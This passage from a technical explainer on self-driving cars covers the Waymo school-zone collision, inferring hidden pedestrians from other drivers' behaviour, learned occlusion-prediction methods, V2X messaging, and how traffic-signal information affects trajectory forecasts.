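The claim amounts to a difference in reaction time of about 0.3 seconds. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, but only 1.3 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The human driver would therefore have begun to brake 2.3 metres later, which is 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. At braking rates of 5 to 9 m/s², the difference is 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. This is plausible, since the student racing car mentioned in the previous section responded 0.3 to 0.4 seconds faster than typical human drivers.

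The Robot Report pointed out that the 14 mph estimate was difficult to verify because Waymo had not released video of the collision. According to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, called for Waymo to release the video, which might show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

Even if the estimate is right, it only compares how quickly a person and a computer would have reacted from the same approach speed, so it does not show that 17 mph was a suitable speed. The next table shows how much the approach speed matters. It assumes braking at 7 m/s², a delay of 0.5 seconds for the Waymo car and 0.8 seconds for a human driver, and a girl who comes into view 7.4 metres ahead. These assumptions reproduce both of Waymo's impact speeds.

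| Driver | Approach speed | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo car | 17 mph | 6 mph |
| Waymo car | 15 mph | stops in time |
| Human | 25 mph | 25 mph |
| Human | 17 mph | 14 mph |
| Human | 15 mph | 9 mph |
| Human | 13 mph | stops in time |

Waymo's car did far better than a human driving at the 25 mph limit, who would have hit the girl before the brakes took effect. But a human who had slowed to 13 mph because of the school would not have hit her, even with slower reactions than the car's.

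Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Axios that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off, or chosen another route, and would not have needed an emergency stop. He noted that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the time of day and the presence of children. Its opening document mentions other children and a crossing guard in the area. The girl was hidden until she ran out, so no predictor could have forecast her path from her motion. But at least some evidence that children might be nearby was available, because the car had just stopped outside the school during drop-off hours.

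It is less clear how slowly a cautious car would have passed the queue. A strict reachable-set planner might have found no acceptable speed, since a child running through a 1-metre gap would reach the car's path before the car could brake. Slowing to 10 mph would not have ruled out every collision, but if the car had braked from 7.4 metres away, it would have stopped halfway to the girl. If the queue was 35 metres long, passing it at 10 mph instead of 17 would have taken about three seconds longer.

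NHTSA has asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones and groups of children. It also requested video of the 30 seconds before the impact, along with the paths the software had planned for the car and predicted for other road users. Those predictions could show whether the software had allowed for anyone emerging from the queue. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

The NTSB had not determined a probable cause by September 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion. In October, Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reported that US regulators were looking into whether Tesla's driverless taxis exceed posted limits near schools.

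## Can a car work out what is hidden, or be told?

A driver who brakes beside a crosswalk has often seen someone about to step out. Lange, Li and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Scene Informer*, use this example to explain how a self-driving car could infer the presence of a pedestrian its own sensors cannot detect. The other driver has a better view, and the braking reveals part of what they see. But drivers also brake for other reasons, such as congestion ahead or a free parking space (Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues, 2026, *Don't double it*).

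### What one slowing car is worth

Suppose a parked van hides one end of a crosswalk from a self-driving car, and on 5% of approaches a pedestrian behind the van is about to step out. An oncoming driver can see the whole crosswalk. Drivers slow down 90% of the time when someone is about to cross, and 10% of the time when nobody is.

In 1,000 approaches, the oncoming driver slows for 45 of the 50 pedestrians, and also slows on 95 of the 950 approaches without one. A pedestrian is therefore present in 45 of 140 slowdowns, or 32%. This is a Bayesian update, which multiplies the odds by how much more likely the behaviour is with a pedestrian than without:

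new odds = old odds × P(slows | pedestrian) / P(slows | no pedestrian) = 1/19 × 0.9/0.1 = 9/19

The last column below is based on the rule from the earlier example of the 1,000 cars and on the assumption that the self-driving car would hit the pedestrian if it kept its speed.

| What the car observes | Chance of a hidden pedestrian | Slowing is justified if a collision costs more than |
|---|---|---|
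| No other road user | 5% | 19 needless slowdowns |
| One driver slows | 32% | 2 |
| Two drivers slow independently | 81% | 0.2 |
| One driver carries on at speed | 0.6% | 171 |

A slowdown is weaker evidence if the other driver may not have a clear view. If there is only a 50% chance that the driver can see the crosswalk, one slowdown raises the probability to 21% instead of 32%. A second car slowing close behind the first adds little evidence, because its driver would slow for the car in front anyway.

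On an empty street, a car has no other drivers from whose behavior it could infer a hidden pedestrian. If another driver is present on only one approach in ten, their braking warns the car of just 9% of the hidden pedestrians.

This reasoning is riskier when a car uses it to justify keeping going. When another driver carries on at speed, the estimated chance of a pedestrian falls to 0.6% if that driver certainly had a clear view, but only to 2.8% if there was a 50% chance that they did. In the second case, a planner that assumes every driver can see the crosswalk would underestimate the chance of a pedestrian almost fivefold.

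### Replaying the scene with someone hidden in it

The percentages above are invented. In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with respect to Uncertainties and Incomplete Knowledge*, Schörner (2025) estimates such probabilities by simulation. The software starts from a moment shortly before the present and places imaginary road users where another driver could see them but the self-driving car could not. It simulates how that driver would have behaved with and without each one, and compares the results with what the driver actually did. It discards any imaginary road user who would have come into view or collided with someone by now.

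Schörner tested this in two simulated scenes, with 200 runs of each. In one, a car on a main road was hidden from the self-driving car, but an oncoming driver gave way to it. By the time the hidden car had come into view in every run, the software had estimated only a 66% chance that it was there, partly because the oncoming driver might instead have been waiting to turn left across the self-driving car's path.

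In the other scene, an oncoming driver braked for a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The software inferred with fairly high confidence that a pedestrian was there while the self-driving car was still 45 metres away, travelling at 10 m/s. From there the car could stop by braking very gently, at 1.1 m/s². In both scenes the oncoming driver noticed the hidden road user and reacted, so the tests do not show what happens when that driver is distracted.

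### Learning from recorded traffic

Neural networks can learn the link between visible traffic and hidden road users from recordings, without an explicit model of how drivers react.

| Method | Input | Output | Training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest-arrival map (2021) | map and 2 s of motion within a 50 m square | earliest time in the next 3 s at which a vehicle reaches each 10 cm cell | later vehicle positions in nuScenes |
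| Scene Informer (2023) | map and 1 s of visible motion | chance that each hidden point is occupied, and possible paths for 4 s | Waymo tracks that simulated obstructions hide from the input |
| MatchInformer (January 2026) | as for Scene Informer | type, position, heading and possible paths of hidden road users | the same tracks, each matched to one prediction |
| Unified risk map (May 2026) | map and the limits of the car's view | risk at points along the car's route | simulated hidden vehicles in Waymo scenes |

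In *Safety-aware Motion Prediction with Unseen Vehicles for Autonomous Driving*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2021) designed the earliest-arrival map to err on the side of early arrival. Predicting a vehicle's arrival too early may make the planner reject a safe path, but predicting it too late may make the planner accept a path that ends in a collision. The training therefore penalises late predictions heavily, with an extra penalty for vehicles that were not in the square before. A smaller term favours later arrival times, because otherwise the network could avoid every late prediction by marking all cells as occupied immediately.

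On nuScenes, the network's prediction was too late in 1.4% of cells, compared with 6.5% for constant velocity and 8.9% for Trajectron++. In 43% of the scenes with new vehicles, the network marked more than half of the area they later occupied. Constant velocity did so in 5% of these scenes and Trajectron++ in 9%. Adding imaginary vehicles at random places on the edge of the square barely improved Trajectron++, so the network had probably learned where vehicles tend to enter.

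However, Ren and colleagues counted a vehicle as unseen if it had been outside the 50-metre square, even if nothing blocked the view of it. The 43% figure also does not include false alarms. The researchers say the predictions depend heavily on traffic density and the usual entry points. The map may therefore give a better starting probability, like the 5% in the crosswalk example, while making little use of how drivers react.

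Scene Informer is closer to the crosswalk reasoning because it uses the motion of visible road users to estimate whether chosen points in a hidden area are occupied. Its labels come from Waymo's recordings, where the labelling software used later frames to follow objects through temporary obstructions. Lange and colleagues calculated which road users other vehicles would hide from the car, removed them from the input and trained the network to recover them. The labels still omit any road users that Waymo's sensors never detected.

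With one hidden area per scene, the network correctly classified 78% of occupied points and 76% of free ones, compared with 68% and 59% for the best earlier method. Lange and colleagues also edited the motion of two visible road users at a junction. When the first was stationary and the second moved forward, the network gave a point in the hidden area a low chance of being occupied. When the first approached fast and the second stood still, the network gave the point a very high chance of being occupied, and most of the predicted paths ran across the junction. The network's estimate clearly depended on how the visible road users moved, but one edited scene cannot show how often such estimates are correct.

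### One hidden car, many alarms

Scene Informer also raises many false alarms, which those accuracy figures don't show. Rothenhäusler and colleagues found that only 1.84% of the points it marked as occupied really were. This is compatible with the accuracy figures because hidden road users occupy so few points. If 58 of 10,000 points are occupied, the network finds about 45 of them but also marks about 2,400 free points as occupied.

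Many of these false alarms are near a real vehicle. Scene Informer's training counts a point as occupied only if it matches the vehicle's position, so an alarm at a neighbouring point is both a false alarm and a miss. The training also gives occupied points 50 times the weight of free ones, so the network does better by marking a cluster of points than by risking a miss. The planner then receives several possible paths for each point in the cluster.

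The weighting also means that the network's scores are not probabilities. If the real chance that a point is occupied is q, the score that minimises the weighted penalty is 50q / (50q + 1 − q). This score passes 50% when q is about 2% and reaches 90% when q is about 15%. A planner that treats these scores as probabilities will slow down far too often.

MatchInformer, the method Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose, pairs each real road user with exactly one prediction before calculating the penalty. It uses Hungarian matching, an algorithm that finds the pairs with the lowest total mismatch score. A pair's score is higher when the prediction is farther from the road user, and lower when the network gave the correct type a higher probability.

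Suppose the network gives a 10% chance of a car at the car's true position and an 80% chance at a point 1.5 metres away. Each point's score is its distance from the car in metres minus three times its probability, and training matches the car with the lowest-scoring point. The true position scores 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 and the other point scores 1.5 − 2.4 = −0.9, so training treats the second point as a correct detection with a small position error. All the other points count as empty, so the network is no longer rewarded for marking a cluster.

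Rothenhäusler and colleagues measured the improvement with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both misses and false alarms. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random ones. With position errors of up to 2 metres allowed, the score rose from 0.27 to 0.40 in the easiest setting. In the hardest, where every nearby road user blocks part of the view, it rose from 0.18 to 0.28. The error at the end of the best predicted path for hidden road users also fell there, from 1.60 to 1.31 metres.

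These scores are still low, and they combine two different tasks. Some of the hidden cars had been in view less than a second earlier, so the network could extrapolate from their motion, but others had never been visible. In one of the two scenes that Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate, both networks missed the car that had never been visible. MatchInformer also gave hidden vehicles in the oncoming lane the wrong heading.

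### Making the training scenes that recordings lack

Recordings contain few cases in which a vehicle comes out of a hidden area into the car's path. Jia, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, therefore generate their own:

1. They place imaginary vehicles at random positions and speeds on stretches of lane that the car cannot see.
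2. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic driving in small steps, gives each vehicle a path.
3. During these steps, the software pushes the path towards a conflict with other traffic while discouraging it from leaving the road.
4. The software calculates risk for each half-metre cell, based on how much traffic passes through it and where a vehicle would come close to the self-driving car.
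5. A second network learns to estimate that risk from the map and the limits of the car's view.

About 92% of the generated motion stayed on the road, compared with 81% when the imaginary vehicles moved at constant velocity. The planner multiplies the estimated risk by the square of the speed, so it tends to slow down in risky places.

Jia and colleagues trained the risk network on 1,000 Waymo scenes and tested it on 100 in which a hidden road user had affected the self-driving car. They compared several planners by time to collision, the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction.

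| Planner | Average shortest time to collision | Frames with less than 3 s to collision | Risk score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for hidden road users | 3.6 s | 16.3 | 1.38 |
| Using Scene Informer's forecasts | 4.3 s | 14.4 | 1.24 |
| Using a simplified reachable-set method | 4.4 s | 10.6 | 0.30 |
| Risk map, recorded scenes only | 4.9 s | 10.0 | 0.71 |
| Risk map with generated scenes | 7.7 s | 5.4 | 0.68 |

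The generated scenes made a clear difference. But the planners controlled only the car's speed along a fixed path, and a car can increase its time to collision by driving more slowly. The reachable-set planner had the best risk score, which Jia and colleagues attribute to its low speeds. They criticise reachable-set methods as too cautious but do not report how long each planner took to complete its route, so the results do not show that the risk map allows faster driving for the same level of safety.

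The risk map cannot make the crosswalk inference because its network receives no information about other road users, so an oncoming driver could brake hard without changing the estimated risk. The map's values are also relative, because dangerous hidden vehicles are far more common in the training scenes than in real traffic. A planner can use the values to rank places by risk, but not to calculate the chance of a collision.

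### When someone disappears from view

Pedestrians often pass behind a parked car for a second or two, leaving a gap in the motion history available to a self-driving car. Many predictors cannot accept a history with gaps. Féry (2024) developed OcclusionFormer in *Toward Occlusion Capable Human Trajectory Prediction*. The model labels each observed position with its time and starts the forecast from the last observed position, so it predicts the person's movement both while they are hidden and afterwards.

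Féry tested it on pedestrians, cyclists and skateboarders filmed by drones, using simulated obstructions. The predictor received up to 3.2 seconds of history and made 20 forecasts of the next 4.8 seconds. These are the final errors for people who were hidden at the moment of the forecast:

| Motion history | Best of 20 paths | Average of 20 paths |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.89 m | 5.31 m |
| With a gap | 1.29 m | 7.32 m |
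| Gap filled by constant velocity | 1.18 m | 5.65 m |

Filling the gap with constant velocity gave lower final errors than the method designed to handle gaps. Féry warns against concluding that this approach is better, partly because it leaves the predictor a shorter period to forecast. It also gives the predictor only one estimate of the person's present position, which may be far from the true one if the person turned or stopped while hidden.

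A person who has not reappeared is probably still in the hidden area, so Féry also gave the predictor a map of that area. The share of forecasts that placed the person there rose from 88% to 98%, but the final error of the best path increased from 1.43 to 1.50 metres. Some paths turned suddenly into the hidden area and then continued in the wrong direction.

*Occlusion-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to reconstruct missing observations before predicting whether a pedestrian will cross. The model's input is the car's own speed and a box around the pedestrian in each of 15 video frames. On PIE, a dataset of city driving, its accuracy was 91% with one frame missing and 90% with five, while the best earlier method fell from 89% to 85%.

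Liu and colleagues chose the missing frames at random, without regard to what might block the view, and five frames last only a sixth of a second at 30 frames per second. Errors in the boxes reduced accuracy much more than missing frames did. With five frames missing, the largest random errors they added cut accuracy from 90% to 71%.

They also show two wrong predictions that a pedestrian would cross. In one, the pedestrian was standing still at a corner, but the car's own movement made the person appear to move. In the other, the pedestrian stepped forward as the car approached and then did not cross, which might have misled a human driver too. Such errors cause unnecessary braking, which is safer than failing to predict that someone will cross.

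Both methods need to have seen the person at least briefly.

### Edging forward to see more

A planner can combine these estimates in a belief, which is a probability for each possible arrangement of hidden road users. The standard framework is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the planner chooses actions by their expected results, including what the car is likely to observe after each one. Schörner's planner for blind junctions uses a POMDP with a model of how the car's view will change as it moves.

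This gives edging forward a value that a simpler planner would not account for. Suppose the corner of a parked van is 3 metres to the left of the car's sensor, and the lane the car needs to check is 4 metres beyond that corner. If the sensor is x metres short of the corner, it can see 3(x + 4)/x metres along the lane.

| Distance from sensor to corner | Visible length of lane |
|---|---|
| 4 m | 6 m |
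| 2 m | 9 m |
| 1 m | 15 m |
| 0.4 m | 33 m |

Moving the last 60 centimetres more than doubles the view, to the 33 metres that the car needed in the earlier example of a side street with a 50 km/h limit. If the sensor is 2 metres behind the front bumper, the bumper is then 1.6 metres past the corner. With a lane 3 metres wide, the bumper is still 90 centimetres short of the lane. A sensor nearer the front of the car would leave more room.

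Suppose there is a 2% chance that pulling out immediately would cause a collision. Edging forward takes two seconds, and 2% of the time, when a vehicle is coming, the car waits another five. The average delay is 2.1 seconds, so edging forward is better if avoiding a collision is worth more than 105 seconds of delay (2.1 ÷ 0.02), which it plainly is.

A car's plan is only as good as its belief about what is hidden. Schörner's inference method places imaginary road users in locations such as main roads and crosswalks, where they should affect visible drivers. It can therefore overlook a child between two queued cars, as can a reachable-set method.

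### Messages from cars and roadside sensors

A pedestrian hidden behind a van may be visible to another car or to a camera on a lamp post. Radio links between vehicles, or between vehicles and roadside equipment (V2X), could pass on that information directly, so the approaching car would not have to infer it from another vehicle's braking.

The simplest message contains a vehicle's own position, speed and braking. In the earlier braking example, the follower needed about 0.35 seconds to recognise that the leader was slowing. A message that took 0.1 seconds would save a quarter of a second, or 3.8 metres at 15 m/s. It could also reach a third car whose view of the leader is blocked.

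In shared perception, a vehicle also sends what its sensors detect. A lidar that records 100,000 points ten times a second, at 16 bytes per point, produces 128 megabits per second. A list of 50 detected objects at 50 bytes each, sent equally often, needs only 0.2 megabits per second, but it leaves out anyone the sender's software failed to detect. Learned summaries of the sensor data are a compromise between the two.

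Two of the experiments above suggest the possible benefit, although neither used radio. In Féry's test, using a complete history instead of one with a gap reduced the best path's final error from 1.29 to 0.89 metres, or 31%. In Lange and colleagues' test of Scene Informer's predictions for visible road users, the final error was 0.99 metres when every road user could block the view and 0.62 metres when nothing was hidden. This comparison is less exact because the two tests covered different sets of visible road users. Real messages would bring smaller gains because they arrive late and contain errors.

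#### Delay and position errors

A vehicle at 15 m/s travels 4.5 metres in 0.3 seconds. If the message includes the time of measurement, the receiver can correct for this by assuming constant velocity. The remaining error is ½at², or 36 centimetres if the vehicle began braking at 8 m/s² just after the measurement. The sender's and receiver's clocks must also agree, since a difference of 0.1 seconds causes an error of 1.5 metres.

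The receiver also has to place the object on its own map. If the sender's estimate of its heading is wrong by 1 degree, an object 50 metres away appears 0.9 metres from its true position. Adding independent position errors of 0.5 metres for each car gives a typical total of about 1.1 metres, enough to make a pedestrian at the kerb appear to be in the road. The receiver can reduce the error by comparing the positions of objects that both cars can see.

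Position errors can also bring back double counting. If two reports place the same pedestrian a metre apart, the receiver may count two people. If a second car only repeats what the first one sent, the receiver must not treat its message as independent evidence, just as it should not treat a car as further evidence when it slows only because the one in front did.

#### False messages and missing ones

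Suppose a hidden pedestrian is about to step out on one approach in 1,000, and a roadside camera detects 90% of such pedestrians. If the camera also gives a false warning on one approach in 1,000, only about 47% of its warnings are correct. A digital signature can confirm which device sent a warning, but not that the warning is correct. Easing off the throttle is still a sensible response to a warning this unreliable, but an emergency stop may not be.

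The absence of a warning is harder to interpret. It could mean that the road is clear, that the camera missed someone, or that nobody with a view of the place has a working radio. So a car should treat the lack of a warning as a reason to speed up only if it knows that a working sensor covers the hidden area.

Most cars on the road in 2026 cannot share what their sensors detect. If 2% of cars could, and three cars had a view of the pedestrian, the chance that at least one could send a warning would be 6%. If 10% of cars could, the chance would be 27%, and at 50% it would be 88%. Roadside sensors avoid this problem, but only where someone has installed them. Inferring the pedestrian's presence from another car's braking works with any attentive driver in any car.

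In the Santa Monica collision, braking 0.05 to 0.1 seconds earlier would have prevented the impact. If the vehicle the girl got out of had detected her and sent a message, the Waymo car might have had that much warning. The Waymo car could have inferred little from the other drivers' behaviour, because they were already queuing.

### Would radio have prevented SAIL's failures?

Rao and colleagues suggest V2X as a remedy for forecasts that fail because information is missing. Looking for new inputs is reasonable, since better training brought only small gains for vehicles that braked abruptly.

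Radio might have helped in the two obstructed scenes. If the hidden cause was another vehicle braking, that vehicle could have reported it, but a warning about a pedestrian or an object in the road would have had to come from something with a view of it, most likely the target vehicle. At the stop line, a broadcast of the signal state might have been enough. The case for radio is weakest where the vehicle stopped behind another, because the one in front may already have been visible.

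Giving a predictor information about hidden road users might not improve its forecasts. SAIL was trained on nuScenes, which leaves out fully hidden road users, so it could not have learned how drivers react to them. Several predictors discussed earlier also made poor use of information about visible neighbours.

However, the planner can act on a message even if the forecast doesn't improve. If the car receives a message that a cyclist is about to ride out in front of the van, the planner can slow the car at once, even while the predictor still forecasts that the van will keep going.

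## What happens to forecasts when the traffic signal is unknown?

Suppose a vehicle is 32 metres from the stop line at a junction and travelling at 12 m/s (43 km/h). Six seconds later, it will be 40 metres beyond the line if its light is green, or standing at the line if its light is red. Its motion so far can be identical in both cases, because a driver who brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s² needs 24 metres to stop and can hold the vehicle's speed for another 8 metres.

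Cars stop for lights far more often than they make emergency stops. Only 2% of the 1,000 cars in the earlier example braked, but at a junction the odds of stopping may be close to even, and a large dataset contains many examples of both outcomes. A predictor with several modes can therefore learn one path that stops at the line and one that crosses it, but without the signal state it has little basis for deciding which is more likely. With even odds, a predictor that minimises squared error with a single path would place the vehicle halfway between the two outcomes, 20 metres beyond the line, which is wrong in both cases.

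### When does braking become visible?

The driver's decision shows up late in the motion history. The table assumes the half-second tracking window described earlier and a tracker that classifies the vehicle as slowing only after its speed has dropped by 1 m/s.

| Driver's braking rate | Where braking begins | Time until the tracker registers it | Distance to the line by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 36 m before the line | 0.75 s | 27.6 m |
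| 3 m/s² | 24 m before the line | 0.58 s | 17.5 m |
| 4 m/s² | 18 m before the line | 0.50 s | 12.5 m |

If the driver brakes at 3 m/s², any forecast made more than 17.5 metres from the stop line is a guess about whether the vehicle will stop. A steady speed is weak evidence of a green light until the vehicle is close, because a driver who has not braked at 24 metres can still stop comfortably. Within 18 metres, stopping would require braking at more than 4 m/s², so a vehicle still at full speed will probably cross.

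Knowing a signal's current colour is not always enough to forecast a vehicle's motion. *Impact of Traffic Lights on Trajectory Forecasting of Human-driven Vehicles* (Oh and Peng, 2019) gives the example of a vehicle waiting at a red light. A sensible forecast would have been that it stayed there, but the light turned green 0.35 seconds later and the vehicle drove off. The timing of the change also matters, because a vehicle that pulls away at 2 m/s² covers 25 metres in five seconds, but only 9 metres in the same five seconds if it starts two seconds later.

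When the light is amber, even a predictor that receives the signal state has to allow for two outcomes. At 12 m/s, a driver who reacts within a second and brakes at 4 m/s² can stop within 30 metres. If the amber lasts three seconds, a driver at that speed can also cross before red from up to 36 metres away. Between 30 and 36 metres, both choices are reasonable. In one of Oh and Peng's recordings, their single-path model forecast a stop, but the driver crossed after the light had turned red. A second model, which gave probabilities for different paths, included both outcomes. *Driver Behavior Estimation at Signalized Intersections Using a Physics-Constrained Decision-Conditioned Autoregressive Transformer* (2026) argues that predictors should model the driver's choice and the resulting path together.

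### The lights a car cannot see

A self-driving car's cameras normally capture only the lights for its own approach. The lights for cross traffic affect where other vehicles will be, though not whether the car itself may go.

The car can partly infer the other lights from its own. Yan and colleagues list the ten combinations of green lights that a typical American four-way junction can show. If the car's own light for driving straight on is green, only three of the ten are possible, and in all three the whole cross road has a red light. If it is red, the other seven are possible. Five of these give some cross traffic a green light, and two give a green light only to other traffic on the car's own road. The car can therefore infer much more about cross traffic from a green light than from a red one.

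| Evidence | What it suggests | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles waiting at a stop line | red for their lane | nobody is waiting, or a driver is waiting for a pedestrian |
| Vehicles crossing at speed | green for their lane, red for conflicting lanes | nobody is crossing, or a driver crosses just after the light changes |
| Past signal timing | how often the light is red, and roughly when it changes | the signal adapts to traffic |
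| The car's own light | which combinations are possible | the light is red, or a tall vehicle hides it |

At an empty junction, the first two kinds of evidence are missing. The signal timing may also be less useful, because many signals respond to approaching vehicles, so a lone vehicle can trigger the change itself. The only other evidence is the motion of the vehicle whose path the car is forecasting, which indicates the light's colour only once the driver has begun to respond to it. SAIL's two junction failures, described earlier, happened in this kind of setting.

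### Inferring the light from traffic

Simple rules can infer many signal states from how vehicles move. *SVBRD-LLM* (2025) uses video in which the lights are hard to read, so its software examines the vehicle nearest the stop line. The software infers that the light is red if the vehicle has stood there long enough, green if it crosses at speed, and possibly amber if it slows continuously but still crosses. The software then takes a vote over several vehicles.

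Yan and colleagues use a more elaborate method for the Waymo data. For each movement, such as a left turn from the north, they average the vehicles' speed and acceleration from one second before to one second after each moment. Speeds above 3.5 m/s or acceleration above 0.5 m/s² suggest green, while speeds below 0.5 m/s or braking harder than 2 m/s² suggest red. The software then selects the permitted combination of lights that best fits these estimates and any states the cameras recorded.

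The researchers tested this on a simulated junction in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where they knew the true signal states. They hid 80% of the states on the approaches the car was not using and changed 5% of the visible ones at random. The method recovered 96% to 98% of all states. In the Waymo recordings, the share of scenes in which a vehicle appeared to run a red light fell from 15.7% to 2.9%. This drop is weaker evidence, because the method assigns signal states to fit the vehicles' motion and would reduce apparent violations even where those states were wrong.

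These results do not carry over directly to a moving car, which has no record of future motion. Yan and colleagues left out Waymo's test scenes because one second of motion was too short for their method, but entrants to Waymo's forecasting challenge receive only one second of history. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan driving dataset, also labels lights from past and future motion. Its system recovered 5.2 times as many states as YOLOv3, a widely used image detector. But it can mistake red for green just after a light turns red, when some drivers are still crossing, and the correct state matters most for forecasting around a change.

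*Agent-aware State Estimation in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a method better suited to a moving car. The method assigns a probability to each combination of lights for the car's own road and the cross road, and rules out illegal ones such as green for both. It assumes that lights usually stay as they are and change in a fixed order, then updates the probabilities using the car's view of its own light and the behaviour of other vehicles.

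Inferring the signal's state may still add little to a forecast. In *Interaction-Based Trajectory Prediction Over a Hybrid Traffic Graph*, training a predictor to estimate the lights as a side task improved its forecasts only slightly. One likely reason is that the predictor estimated the lights from vehicle motion it already had, so the estimate contained no new evidence.

Records from many earlier trips add evidence about a signal's timing. *Traffic Signal Phase and Timing Estimation with Large-Scale Floating Car Data* (2025) reconstructs this timing from the position data of ordinary vehicles. Its estimate of the signal phase was within five seconds of the truth in 76.4% of cases and within three seconds in 69.6%. A vehicle at 12 m/s travels 60 metres in five seconds, so these estimates can help predict how often a light is red, but often not whether it will be red when a particular vehicle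 arrives.

### How much does knowing the signal improve a forecast?

Oh and Peng ran the clearest test of this, using 27 months of recordings from 50 cars at one junction in Ann Arbor, where roadside radio equipment had logged the lights' exact timing. They trained four models with different inputs and tested them on about 3,100 short recordings. Each model received two seconds of motion history and returned a single predicted path. The models with signal information received the future colours as well as the present one, as if the junction had broadcast its schedule.

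These are the average errors after five seconds for three of the models:

| What the light did | Signals only | Vehicle ahead only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed green | 2.3 m | 4.5 m | 3.5 m |
| Stayed red | 0.3 m | 0.9 m | 6.7 m |
| Green to amber | 0.8 m | 5.0 m | 2.6 m |
| Amber to red | 1.3 m | 2.0 m | 2.3 m |
| Red to green | 0.3 m | 0.5 m | 8.5 m |

Signal information helped in every case. The fourth model, which received information about both the signals and the vehicle ahead, did slightly worse than the model with signals only. Oh and Peng suggest this was because it also had to predict what the vehicle ahead would do. In 32 longer recordings, in which the light went from green through amber to red, the error after 15 seconds was 0.7 metres with signals and 105 metres with neither input.

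The vehicle ahead looks like a good substitute for the signal when the light stays red or turns green, but the table may exaggerate its value. Oh and Peng predict that vehicle's motion with a model that itself uses the traffic lights. If they used that model here too, the "vehicle ahead only" results contain some signal information. They also point out that the vehicle ahead helps little when it is far away or when the light is about to change.

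Newer tests found much smaller benefits. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Informed Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction at Signalized Intersections for Infrastructure-to-Everything*, present I2XTraj, a predictor that runs on roadside equipment. It receives the time remaining for each colour and forecasts the next five seconds. *V2X-RECT* (2025) describes a predictor that combines roadside and vehicle data, tested on recordings from the same collection of junctions. *Video Killed the HD-Map* (2023) uses aerial photographs instead of a map and draws the signal states onto them. All three compared versions with and without the signals, and scored the best of six paths:

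| Test | Final error with signals | Final error without signals | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2XTraj, one vehicle | 1.49 m | 1.53 m | 2.6% |
| I2XTraj, all vehicles together | 1.12 m | 1.21 m | 7.4% |
| *V2X-RECT* | 0.80 m | 0.85 m | 5.9% |
| *Video Killed the HD-Map* | 0.77 m | 0.88 m | 12.5% |

The scoring probably explains much of the difference from Oh and Peng's results, because knowing the signal mainly improves the probabilities assigned to each path, which minFDE does not measure. In the opening example, a predictor that includes both a stop and a crossing in its forecasts scores perfectly without information about the signal, although its more probable path will be 40 metres wrong about half the time.

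These averages also include many vehicles for which the light makes no difference, such as those that have already left the junction. If the light mattered for only one vehicle in 50, an average improvement of 9 centimetres would mean 4.5 metres for each of those vehicles.

A predictor may also fail to use the signal it receives. *V2X-RECT* shows an example in which a vehicle faces a red light, and some of its predicted paths stop while others continue through the junction. The paper attributes this to a shortage of signal data in training.

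Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found a similar fault in VAD, an end-to-end planner. In several nuScenes examples, VAD planned to drive on at a red light that was visible in its camera images. The researchers then trained it to detect lights and signs and gave it information about which lanes they control. They compared this version with two simple rules for stopping:

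| Planner | Difference from the human driver's path after 3 s | Collision rate within 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| VAD | 1.05 m | 0.41% |
| VAD, stopping for any red light within 30 m | 1.43 m | 0.76% |
| VAD, stopping only for red lights that control its lane | 1.07 m | 0.35% |
| VAD trained on lights, signs and lanes | 0.92 m | 0.26% |

The planner performed worse when it stopped for every visible red light, because many of the lights applied to other lanes. The software needs to know which lane a light controls for the light's colour to be useful.

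There is little evidence on incorrect signals. Zhang and colleagues randomly deleted some detected lights and signs and added false ones, and report that another planner's performance declined gradually. But none of the predictor tests above supplied the wrong colour, which could do more harm than supplying none. A predictor that relies on a false green may give almost no probability to a stop, while one whose input marks the state as missing can still treat both stopping and continuing as likely. Data are also limited, as only three of the six forecasting datasets compared in *WOMD-LiDAR* (2023) include signal states.

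### Junctions without signals

At a stop sign or an unmarked junction, there is no light to detect, so drivers decide who goes first from road priority, order of arrival and each other's small movements. The right forecast for one vehicle therefore depends on what the others do, including the self-driving car. When two cars arrive together, both may pull out if each predicts that the other will wait, or both may stay put if each predicts that the other will go.

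A small movement can resolve this. A car that pulls away at 1 m/s² moves 50 centimetres in the first second, which is enough for the other car's tracker to register. So edging forward shows the other driver what the car intends to do, and it also gives the car a better view.

However, the same action can have different meanings. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) includes two scenes in which a self-driving car waits to join a main road while a building blocks its view to one side. In one, a vehicle on the main road comes to a rolling stop. The car infers that the driver is giving way to hidden traffic, so it stops too. In the other, a vehicle on the main road stops for longer, and its driver does not seem to want to turn. The car infers that something hidden is blocking that vehicle's path and uses the gap to pull out.

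The researchers designed these scenes to test explanations of driving decisions, so the scenes do not show how often such inferences are right. Constant-velocity prediction makes large errors at SIREN-Bench's stop sign with crossing traffic, which suggests that it cannot replace these inferences.

### Signals that broadcast their timing

Vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) radio can supply the signal states that cameras miss. A signal phase and timing (SPaT) message gives the current state of each group of lights, usually with the earliest and latest times it could change. A separate map message links each lane to its group of lights. Equipment typically sends the SPaT message about ten times a second.

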